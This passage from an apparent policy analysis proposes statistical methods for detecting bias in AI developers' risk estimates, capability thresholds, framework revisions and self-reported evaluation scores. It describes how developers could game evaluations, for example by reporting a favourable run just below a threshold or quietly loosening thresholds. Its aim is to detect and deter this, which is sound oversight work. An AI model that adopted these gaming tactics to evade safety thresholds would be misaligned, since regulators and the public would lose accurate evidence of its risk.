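All developers could assess the same hypothetical scenario, much as European banks model identical portfolios. For example, a company might give ten million users a model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, with filters that stop 95% of dangerous requests. Each developer would state the probability that criminals use the model to cause more than €1 billion in damage within 12 months.

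If Alder answers 0.5% and Birch answers 2%, the difference can't come from their models or customers, because the scenario fixes both. If each also gives the word it would use for that probability in a model report, researchers can partly interpret the wording in other filings. They might learn that Alder calls 0.5% "moderate" and Birch calls it "low".

Scenarios can also help detect favouritism. Suppose a scenario describes a system much like Alder's latest model, and Alder puts the probability of harm at 2% after estimating 0.5% for its own model. Alder may be underestimating its own model's risk, or it may know about safeguards that the scenario left out. Researchers could add those safeguards to the scenario and ask Alder for a new estimate.

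As with the banks' portfolios, agreement would not show that the answers are right. If all eight developers answer 0.5% and the right answer is 5%, their answers will look consistent, and there will be no outcome to check them against because the scenario never happens.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. Participants in a Delphi study usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own, so some of the experts' final agreement may come from the procedure. A mandate that used this method should therefore preserve the first-round answers.

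The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). A developer's estimate of "very low" may be compatible with this. If eight developers contributed equally to one such risk, a 10% chance over five years would come to about 0.26% per developer per year, which a company could sincerely call very low.

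### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies, a trusted theory or personal judgement. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones because the physics is well understood. AI extinction has no comparable past events or trusted theory, so forecasters have to use judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of AI-caused extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

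They add that a good track record doesn't solve this, because exaggerating tail risks barely changes a forecaster's overall score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart by their Brier scores would take on the order of a trillion forecasts.

That figure applies to scores averaged over every kind of event. A researcher who looked only at the forecasts of 1% would need far fewer. If those events had a one-in-a-million chance, about 300 independent forecasts with no event would be enough to reject the 1% figure at the 5% level. For the milder exaggeration in their example, where the true chances average 0.5%, it would take about 1,600. Developers might eventually produce 300 resolved forecasts about rare safeguard failures, but they won't for catastrophes, so the objection still holds for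 catastrophes.

A product manager at Metaculus, a forecasting website, argued in a published reply that people understand phrases like "very unlikely" differently, and that numbers let them see where they disagree. In the reply's example, a sceptic puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. Both consider how they would revise their estimates if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would move to one in a thousand. The worried person, who gives it an 80% chance, would move only to 10.2%.

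The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it, is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's stated total. This mistake supports the reply, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had just said "negligible". Researchers could check developers' estimates the same way by asking for the probability of a warning event, the risk if it happens and the overall risk. They could do this without waiting for an outcome, though consistent answers could still all be too low.

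Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't object to academic forecasts of extinction, and they favour forecasts of AI milestones, but they argue that a guess can't justify a government restricting people's freedom. A study of bias can use badly founded numbers, because its purpose is to find out whether they err in a consistent direction. Their weak basis still limits what the study can find. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters exaggerate extinction risk, partly because worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. Developers, however, have a financial reason to understate the risk, and pooling their estimates of catastrophe won't show which effect is stronger. Anyone who publishes an average of these estimates should include the spread and the developers' reasoning, or readers may mistake the average for a measurement.

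*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving such probabilities legal force. AI models with read-only access to a developer's code, training runs and research notes would forecast dangerous events up to 12 months ahead. If a probability exceeded a set limit, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing development until the forecast fell. Catastrophes are too rare to test the system, so the models would also forecast release dates, benchmark scores and security incidents short of disaster. Regulators would not use the models until they had performed well against human forecasters.

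Abaluck's template for a forecast is much stricter than Measure 3.4. It specifies a condition, an outcome with a severity threshold, a deadline, a geographic scope and the model's causal role. The worked example is the probability that, if OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards, a biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause. A researcher would know exactly what the probability meant but might never be able to score the forecast. If OpenAI added the safeguards, the condition would not be met. If the incident did happen, investigators might not agree on how much the model had contributed.

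Success on more common events would be good evidence that the system forecasts those events well, but regulators would still have to assume that this skill extends to disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption. Regulators might accept it for a minor response, such as an extra audit, but want more evidence before ordering a pause.

Triggers based on developers' risk estimates would also affect the estimates themselves. German banks reported lower default probabilities when those figures determined how much capital they had to hold. Abaluck would reduce this problem by having outside systems make the forecasts, although developers could still hide information from those systems. The EU Code leaves the estimates to developers. A regulator could test for the same effect by also asking developers to estimate comparable risks, with no consequences for any release, and comparing the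 two sets.

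## Evaluation thresholds and the record of their revision

Most developers tie safeguards to what a model can do, which they assess with tests, and few tie them to a stated probability of harm. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Risk Tiers* that a risk tier fixes those safeguards in advance.

Suppose Alder sets a threshold of 80% on 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. A model that scores 83% needs stronger filters and tighter security before release, while one that scores 77% can be released as is. A difference of six questions could delay a launch by months, so Alder has a commercial interest in how it words the threshold and runs the test.

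Developers use judgement to decide whether an evaluation score triggers a duty. OpenAI, for example, weighs all the evidence. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and then draw up a response plan.

Thresholds also differ in the duties they trigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons commit it to keep at least its existing filters, access controls and security, while its threshold for high-stakes sabotage commits it to describe its models' capabilities and how it monitors them. A company has less reason to avoid a threshold that requires a description than one that delays a release, so researchers need to record the duty along with the threshold.

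### What Measure 4.1 requires

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code requires signatories to define tiers of model capability for each severe risk. The tiers must be "measurable" and include at least one that the model has not reached (Samwald et al.). A signatory may use other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk is not on the Code's list of risks that every signatory must assess.

The measure doesn't define "measurable" or require a number. A tier such as "can help a novice make a known weapon" might qualify if the developer explains how it would determine whether a model has reached it. Because the measure requires an unreached tier, a developer whose model reaches the top tier must add another to its framework. Researchers should count new top tiers separately from changes that make existing tiers harder to reach.

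Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for several kinds of error, including weak elicitation, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose other testers later scored Alder's past models an average of eight points higher than Alder had. With an eight-point margin, Alder would act at 72% instead of 80%, so a model that scored 74% would need the stronger safeguards. In the model report, signatories must give details of their margins and all the relevant test results, but they may describe a margin in words.

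### Current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the current frameworks of OpenAI, Google and xAI all cover chemical and biological weapons. None of the four specifies a test score that would settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

| Developer | What a model must be able to do | How the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A separate threshold covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon | Judgement; Anthropic has not fixed the deciding tests in advance |
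| OpenAI | Tier 2: help a novice create a known threat. Tier 3: help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without human help | Score levels set in advance but not published, then a judgement of all the evidence |
| Google | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Unpublished alert thresholds, then a judgement |
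| xAI | Not described; xAI refers to tiers without setting them out | An "overall judgment" of all the evidence |

xAI did publish numbers until June 2026. In its December 2025 framework, xAI would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The limit for biology and chemistry concerned safeguards, since it measured how often a model answered dangerous questions and not how much it knew. xAI planned to add more numerical thresholds, but its next version, six months later, had none. An outsider who had begun to compare xAI's answer rates with the 1-in-20 limit could not continue.

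Some of the verbal thresholds contain numbers. Anthropic explains that the rare experts might number in the hundreds, that the team using the model might have millions of dollars, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. These details would help two assessors agree on what the threshold means, but they don't measure how far a model is from it.

Anthropic uses more numbers in its threshold for AI that automates research. The threshold is crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of ordinary progress in one. If methods and computing power together normally improve ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year. Researchers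 could at least argue about whether that had happened, though they would still need judgement to decide how much of it was due to automation.

AI companies often set vague thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, because they often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

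### Measuring the distance to a threshold

Researchers could analyze much more if each developer filed the threshold, the date it was set, the model's score and the uncertainty of that score. The simplest calculation would be the difference between the score and the threshold.

If Alder's model scores 74% on the 100 questions, it is six points below the threshold. The standard error of the score is the square root of 0.74 × 0.26 / 100, or 4.4 points, so the distance is about 1.4 standard errors. Suppose Birch's model scores 44% on a different test with 400 questions and a threshold of 50%. It is also six points below, but its standard error is only 2.5 points, so the distance is 2.4 standard errors. Birch therefore has better evidence than Alder that its model's true score is below the threshold.

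Comparing the two raw scores would tell us little, because one test may be much harder than the other. But researchers can pool the distances between scores and thresholds, since each developer has chosen the score at which its own test should trigger a duty. The VaR studies similarly pooled banks with different portfolios.

Outsiders can also measure the distance to a threshold in releases. If Alder's models typically gain ten points on this test with each release, the next one will probably cross the threshold. A forecast that the next tier is three years away would then need an explanation.

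Companies already make decisions based on how far a model is from a capability threshold, without measuring that distance. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If Anthropic had reported that distance as a number, researchers could have checked how often the next model crossed a threshold.

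### Results clustered just below a threshold

If developers have reason to avoid crossing a threshold, a suspiciously large number of results may fall just below it. To test for this, researchers count the results within a narrow range on either side of each threshold, such as five points. In a range this narrow, an undistorted score should be about equally likely to fall on either side.

Suppose developers publish 40 results a year and ten of them are inside the window. If each side of the threshold is equally likely, eight or more of the ten would fall below it about 5.5% of the time, and nine or more about 1.1% of the time. A researcher using the usual 5% standard would therefore need at least nine below to infer distortion. If developers do distort their results, so that each has a 70% chance of falling below, researchers would detect the distortion in only about 15% of years.

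After five years, they would have 50 results inside the window and would need 32 of them below the threshold. They would then detect the same distortion about 86% of the time. But few tests would stay in use that long. Several results may also come from the same model, in which case the 50 would contain less information than 50 independent results. Widening the window to 15 points would add results, but a model that far below a threshold is probably just weaker, so the assumption of an even split would fail.

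That assumption is doubtful even in a narrow window. Developers set thresholds above what their current models can do, as Measure 4.1 requires for at least one tier, and they may stop running a test once their models pass it. Both practices put more results below thresholds than above them, even if no one distorts the results. Researchers can allow for this by repeating the count around an invented threshold, say ten points lower, or on tests that trigger no duty. If seven of ten results fall below the real threshold and seven of ten also fall below the invented one, the comparison shows no sign of clustering.

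Scores can also cluster just below a threshold for a good reason. A developer that removes weapons data from its training material to keep a model below an 80% threshold is doing what a regulator would hope for. Another developer might test less thoroughly, or try several prompts and report the run that scored 79%. A count of scores near the threshold would not distinguish these cases, but an outside tester should also get a low score from the model trained without the weapons data.

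### Whether thresholds move as scores approach

Dated thresholds and scores would also let researchers test whether developers loosen thresholds that their models are close to reaching. Suppose researchers find 24 occasions when a developer updated its framework and could have changed a numerical threshold.

| Latest score before the update | Threshold loosened | Not loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Within five points of the threshold | 5 | 3 |
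| Further below | 2 | 14 |

If loosening were unrelated to distance, at least five of the seven loosened thresholds would fall in the top row by chance only about 2% of the time. The real evidence would be somewhat weaker, because one company may account for several of the occasions. Researchers should also count the thresholds that developers tightened.

This analysis depends on when the developer learned the score, not when it published the score. Suppose Alder runs a test in February, loosens the threshold in March and publishes the score in May. A researcher who had only the publication dates would wrongly conclude that Alder changed the threshold before it knew the result.

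Google openly allows staff to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if they judge that the model is still distant from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. This makes sense when the alert came too early, but the same rule would let Google change the threshold every time a model reached it. With a record of each change, researchers could check how often the next model turned out to be at the critical level. If that happened after one change in ten, the staff's judgement would look sound, but if it happened after seven, Google would need a larger buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level.

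### The case for flexible thresholds

Tests become less useful over time. When every new model scores between 95% and 98% on a test, it can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one. Testers also discover that questions have leaked into training data. A regulator who banned revisions would force developers to keep using tests that no longer measure the danger.

Several companies avoid fixed numerical thresholds. Microsoft, as quoted by METR, says it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, though it hopes its recommendations will become more specific.

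These are good reasons to let developers change thresholds, but they don't justify leaving the old ones out of the record. A rule that penalized every change could make the record worse, because companies could avoid the penalty by writing vague thresholds like "severe harm" instead of numbers. A better rule would let developers change thresholds freely but require them to file the old threshold, the new one, the date, the reason and the latest score on the old test.

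Researchers could then check some of the reasons developers give. Suppose Cedar replaces a test that had an 80% threshold and says the test had become too easy for current models. If Cedar's latest model scored 97%, this is plausible. If it scored 78%, the test still had plenty of room to distinguish between models, and Cedar needs a better explanation.

Cedar should also run the same model on both tests. If the model was two points below the old threshold and is 19 points below the new one, the change moved it further from triggering safeguards. The old test may have overestimated the danger, and later evidence might confirm that. But if replacement tests almost always move models further from the threshold, across many developers, faulty tests don't fully explain the pattern. Researchers found switched outcomes in clinical trials in a similar way.

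### What developers reveal about their revisions

The best evidence on how thresholds and other commitments have changed is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with every changelog, redline or announcement in which a developer explained a revision. Only seven of the twelve had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven and traced 710 instances of commitments, counting any statement that commits a developer to a practice, however weakly.

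A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn of the change. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: the reader would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta's changelog, for example, states that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
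- Partially announced: the reader would learn that something in the area had changed, but not how. Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it updates its framework, when it had moved from discussing improvements every six months to at least every twelve.
- Silent: the reader would not learn of the change at all. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. It replaced this with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, which none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned.

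The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the explanation doesn't identify. The strict version counts partial announcements as silent, while the lenient version doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Developers had published an explanation for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate was 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate was 118/392, or 30%. The other four pairs have no rate because they were from xAI, which published no explanation for any of its revisions.

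Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so it doesn't mean that frameworks became weaker overall. If each new commitment counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up just under half of all changes. Zhu also coded changes that strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another as weakenings. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

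On the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. If changes were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. They are not fully independent, because one person may write the whole changelog, but weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears, with 33% of weakenings silent and 30% of strengthenings. So developers mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about weakenings.

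### A threshold that lost its number

Thresholds and triggers account for 69 of the material changes, and Zhu found that these changes repeatedly removed a numerical reference point. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research applied to a model that "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In September, the company changed this to a model that "has been used" to substantially accelerate progress "from historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

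The "2x" was only an example, so its removal may matter less than two other changes in the same sentence. The old threshold covered a model that could accelerate research, while the new one applies only after somebody has used a model to do so. The baseline also changed from a fixed one to "historical rates". If progress speeds up in 2026, that year may later count towards those rates, and a future model would have to cause a larger acceleration to cross the threshold. A researcher who tracked the threshold only by its name would miss these changes.

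Anthropic also removed a numerical threshold. Until February 2026, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in methods, could trigger a new assessment of a model. Version 3.0 replaced that trigger with risk reports every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but did not mention removing the fourfold trigger.

Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced under the same version label or at the same address. Most of the changes were trivial, but Meta changed the condition under which it would not release a model. A researcher with only one copy of "version 1.1" could attribute the wrong threshold to Meta, so mandates need rules for archiving.

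### Language models as coders

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model helped with the first pass over all 710 rows. Zhu, who had designed the codebook and held the hypothesis, then reviewed 244 of them individually. The model repeated the coding three times from scratch, and Zhu re-examined the 249 rows where any run disagreed with the existing codes. Fresh copies of the model then recoded those rows without seeing the earlier codes.

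After these checks, Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced, and the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% because it counts both categories as silent. The 30% figure is much less reliable than the 64% figure, since it depends on whether a vague sentence counts as a mention.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. Agreement on how fully developers had announced the changes was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Still, the strict rates in this sample were 52% and 55% with the new coders and 58% with Zhu's codes, so a different coder would probably not overturn the main finding.

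All the coders were Claude models, so a shared habit, such as reading vague sentences generously, would not show up as disagreement. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also accounts for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the silent revision rates. Zhu has released the documents and codes, so a few human coders could check a sample without repeating the whole study.

The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. There are no comparable figures for other industries, so nobody knows whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent. Changelog writers may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments, although this would not explain why they were vaguer about weakenings.

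Zhu found that developers weakened existing commitments more often than they strengthened them, but did not compare the revisions with test scores. The study therefore does not show whether developers weakened commitments when a model was about to cross a threshold, which is the largest gap for research on bias in thresholds. Researchers could add scores from model reports to Zhu's dated versions, but only for the few thresholds that contain numbers.

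### Changelogs, justifications and redlines

The EU and California both require developers to explain revisions. The EU does this through the changelog in Measure 1.3 of its Code. California's act requires a large developer that makes a material modification to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't define "material modification". Neither jurisdiction requires a redline, which marks every change to the text.

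| | EU changelog | California justification | Redline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old wording | Not required | Not required | Shown |
| Every changed commitment | Not required | Not required | Shown, mixed with minor edits |
| Whether each change is stricter or looser | Not required | Not required | Readers must work it out |
| Reason for the change | Required | Required | Not shown |
| Who receives it | AI Office | Public | Depends on the developer |

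A short general statement can satisfy either of the existing duties. In June 2026, Anthropic revised its compliance framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements. In the changelog, which Zhu reproduces, Anthropic wrote that it changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but not whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach. Outsiders couldn't check, because when Zhu collected the documents, the earlier versions were no longer on the site that had hosted them.

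Longer explanations don't solve the problem. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words on version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict standard. The strict rate of silence was slightly lower for lists (61%) than for prose (70%), but with only eight pairs the difference could be due to chance. The California duty has not visibly helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for revisions before it took effect in January 2026 and 67% for those after, though there are too few revisions to attribute the increase to the law.

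Anthropic has published redlines for several revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu traced the changes from version 3.0 to 3.1 to see what a redline adds. The redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three. But the redline marked editorial changes in the same way, and Anthropic did not state in any publication which way the commitment had moved in two of the five changes. Redlines therefore avoid omissions, but readers must interpret the changes themselves.

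Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would be more useful than a redline alone, but developers would be classifying their own changes and might call a looser threshold a clarification. If the mandate required both, readers could check the list against the redline.

Even together, the list and the redline would not show how close the developer's models were to the threshold. Suppose Cedar's redline shows that it replaced a threshold of 80% on an old test with 60% on a new one, and Cedar writes in its changelog that the new test is better. Readers would still not know that Cedar's latest model had scored 78% on the old test a month earlier. The AI Office could find out, because it receives model reports as well as frameworks. In California, an outsider could connect the score to the revision only if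 Cedar chose to include the score and test date in its published summary.

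## Evaluation results from developers and from outside testers

A published score is still the developer's own measurement. Cedar chose the prompts and tools used to get its 78% score and graded the answers itself. The clearest way to find out whether such measurements tend to err in one direction is for an outsider to run the same test on the same model under the same settings and compare the two scores.

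### Pairing the scores

For each test i, the paired difference is

d_i = F_i − T_i

where F_i is the first-party score and T_i the third-party score. The average difference over n tests estimates how far the developer leans relative to the outsider. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

Suppose Alder and an outside laboratory both run six tests of dangerous abilities on one model.

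| Test | Alder's score | Outside score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 66 | −4 |
| 2 | 48 | 55 | −7 |
| 3 | 71 | 70 | +1 |
| 4 | 35 | 43 | −8 |
| 5 | 54 | 60 | −6 |
| 6 | 66 | 69 | −3 |

Alder's scores are 4.5 points lower on average. The differences have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the standard error is 1.3 points and the gap is about 3.4 standard errors. With only six pairs, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 2% of the time.

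Pairing helps because tests vary widely in difficulty. If the laboratory had run six different tests with the same spread of scores, the standard error would have been about 6.8 points, and a 4.5-point gap could easily have been due to chance.

The outside score isn't necessarily accurate, though. If neither the developer nor the outside tester gets the model's best performance, both scores will be too low and the difference between them may be zero.

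### How a mismatch imitates bias

The comparison works only if the two testers did the same thing. Each row below describes an innocent mismatch that would shift the difference.

| What must match | Example of a mismatch | Developer's score compared with the outsider's |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The outsider tests an early snapshot, the developer the final model | Usually higher |
| Safeguards | The outsider tests the public version, which refuses dangerous requests | Higher on danger tests |
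| Prompts | The developer refined its prompts on earlier models | Higher |
| Tools | Only the developer lets the model run code | Higher |
| Computing power | The developer allows five attempts at each task, the outsider one | Higher |
| Other elicitation | Only the outsider trains the model further for the test | Lower |
| Scoring | Only the outsider gives credit for partly correct answers | Lower |

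The number of attempts allowed can change a score substantially. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave some weapons-related results as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would score about 83% this way, if the attempts are independent. A developer could therefore accurately report 83% for the same model that an outsider, allowing one attempt, would accurately report at 30%.

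Model versions also differ in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Outside organizations also sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so that it could compare them with its own results for the snapshots and the final version. This is close to the paired comparison above, and a mandate could require developers to publish both their own scores and the outside testers' scores.

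The software used to run a test can change a model's score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaMA 65B has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge exam because the testers used different software. If a developer had published the higher score and an outsider the lower, the developer would have appeared to exaggerate by about 15 points.

Batzner and colleagues also tried to reproduce published results for three models on fourteen benchmarks. On one benchmark, the same recipe selected different questions than the official run had used. On another, the official record contained only empty answers from one model, all scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and slightly higher scores. They could trace these problems because they had the model's answer to each question, whereas the total scores would have shown only that the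 results disagreed.

### Opposite incentives on different tests

Developers would like high scores on commercial benchmarks and low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, so researchers shouldn't average the gaps between developers' and outside testers' scores across the two kinds of test. If a developer's scores are five points above outside testers' in programming and five points below in weapons biology, the average gap is zero, although both gaps favour the developer.

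Comparing the two gaps can also expose a bias that a mismatch in testing conditions hides. Suppose Birch's better tools raise all its scores by six points relative to outsiders', but its staff stop looking for better prompts too early on danger tests, which lowers those scores by six. Birch's scores will then match the outsiders' on danger tests, making it look unbiased, but will be six points higher on programming tests. The unequal gaps show that something differs between the two kinds of test.

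This works only if the mismatch affects both kinds of test equally, which it often won't. If outsiders test the public version of Birch's model, the model's refusals will lower the scores they get on danger tests but not on programming tests. That would make Birch's own danger scores look relatively high and could hide the bias again. Birch may also have put its best engineers on programming for ordinary business reasons. So even with results on both kinds of test, researchers would still need the settings.

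### What published scores allow

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) show that the public record seldom lets readers compare developers' results with those of outside testers. They assembled 101,955 results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party, and just 180 had both a first-party and a third-party report.

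They also checked whether each entry, meaning a combination of model, benchmark and metric, included the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For most tests, they required only the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and the maximum output length. Even so, 96.5% of entries lacked at least one basic setting. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits, and no entry had either.

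Developers' reporting was worst in the 180 pairings with both kinds of report, which matter most for a study of bias. First-party results in these pairings included none of the basic settings, while third-party results included 16.6% of them on average. A researcher could calculate the difference between the scores but could almost never confirm that the testers had used the same settings.

Reuel and colleagues flag a divergence when the highest and lowest scores from different parties are more than 5% of the scale apart. They report the frequency of divergence in two ways:

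- Of the roughly 900 pairings with several reporters, 7.2% diverge on at least one metric.
- Of the 181 cases in which several organizations had scores on the same metric, 94, or 51.9%, diverge.

The figures are far apart because they have different denominators. The 181 comparable cases fall in at most 181 of the 900 pairings. The 7.2% figure counts the other 700 or more pairings as having no divergence, although they had no scores to compare. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better guide to how often testers disagree when their results can be compared, though organizations may be more likely to test the same thing when a result is already in dispute.

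Neither figure shows that developers are biased, because the calculation ignores who reported the higher score. The disagreement may also be between two outside testers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Meta's Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Some apparent disagreements may also come from merging different tests under one name. Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of 200 benchmark names and found that their software had identified 77.4% correctly.

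The 5% rule also doesn't account for chance. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test, with a 50% chance of getting each of 60 questions right and the same result every time on the other 40. Two honestly reported runs would differ by more than five points nearly a third of the time. With five runs, the highest and lowest scores would differ by that much about 85% of the time, so the most popular models would be flagged most often because they are tested more. A test for bias needs the signed difference between each pair of results and the standard error of that difference.

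These results come largely from public benchmarks, but developers often keep their tests of dangerous abilities private. Even with a complete version of the database, outsiders might therefore learn little about the scores that trigger safeguards.

### How much detail each side reports

Outside testers also describe their work more fully than developers do, at least on social harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* graded developers' release reports and the later reports from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics, including bias against social groups, privacy and environmental costs. A report scored 0 if it contained no evaluation of a topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

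Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic, so a study that did not cover privacy would not have turned up in the search for privacy evaluations, whereas a developer's release report got a zero for every topic it left out. The grades also measure detail, not accuracy.

### Two standards for reporting a test

Two recent standards would give researchers much of the missing information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Readers give a model report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. *Every Eval Ever* is a data schema, a fixed set of labelled fields that lets software read results from any source.

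| Information | STREAM | *Every Eval Ever* |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | Not among the criteria | Developer, independent party or the contributor of the record |
| Model | Exact version and the safeguards active during the test | Name and how the tester reached the model |
| Settings | Elicitation methods in detail | Temperature, length limit and similar settings, if known |
| Scoring | Method, graders and quality checks | Metric, its range and whether a higher score is better |
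| Uncertainty | Margin of error and number of runs | Standard error or confidence interval, if known |
| Individual answers | At least one example | All answers, in an optional file |

STREAM also calls for context that a database of scores lacks. The developer must state which score ranges would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those ranges before running the test. It must also predict how models will perform in the near future, so researchers could check its forecasts as well as its scores.

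The two standards make opposite compromises. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, requires a lot from each report, so a developer that follows it fully would provide most of what a paired comparison needs. But STREAM is voluntary, and Reuel and colleagues, who include it in their survey of reporting standards, observe that most of these standards remain proposals.

Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records so that they can include existing results. By May 2026, they had collected more than 200,000 results, and their database covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 formats. Contributors converted much of this data from old leaderboards, papers and software logs, and they couldn't recover settings that nobody had recorded. When each format is weighted equally, only 23% of records include the temperature. Developers do not yet routinely use the schema to report their results.

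Under a useful rule in *Every Eval Ever*, nobody can overwrite an accepted record. For example, the database keeps two different scores for LLaMA 65B, along with the information that explains why they differ. Contributors fix errors by adding a correction, so researchers can still see what the original tester reported.

Publishing every detail of a danger test would be unwise because the questions might help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold such details if they give them to an independent body, which then confirms in the model report that it received them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), by Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, proposes a stricter rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would list each safety claim with its evidence and show sensitive material to confidential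 reviewers. If they couldn't share the material even in confidence, they could mention the claim but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold.

A paired comparison requires even less public disclosure. An independent body could confirm that two testers used the same questions and settings, then publish only their scores.

### What the EU Code adds

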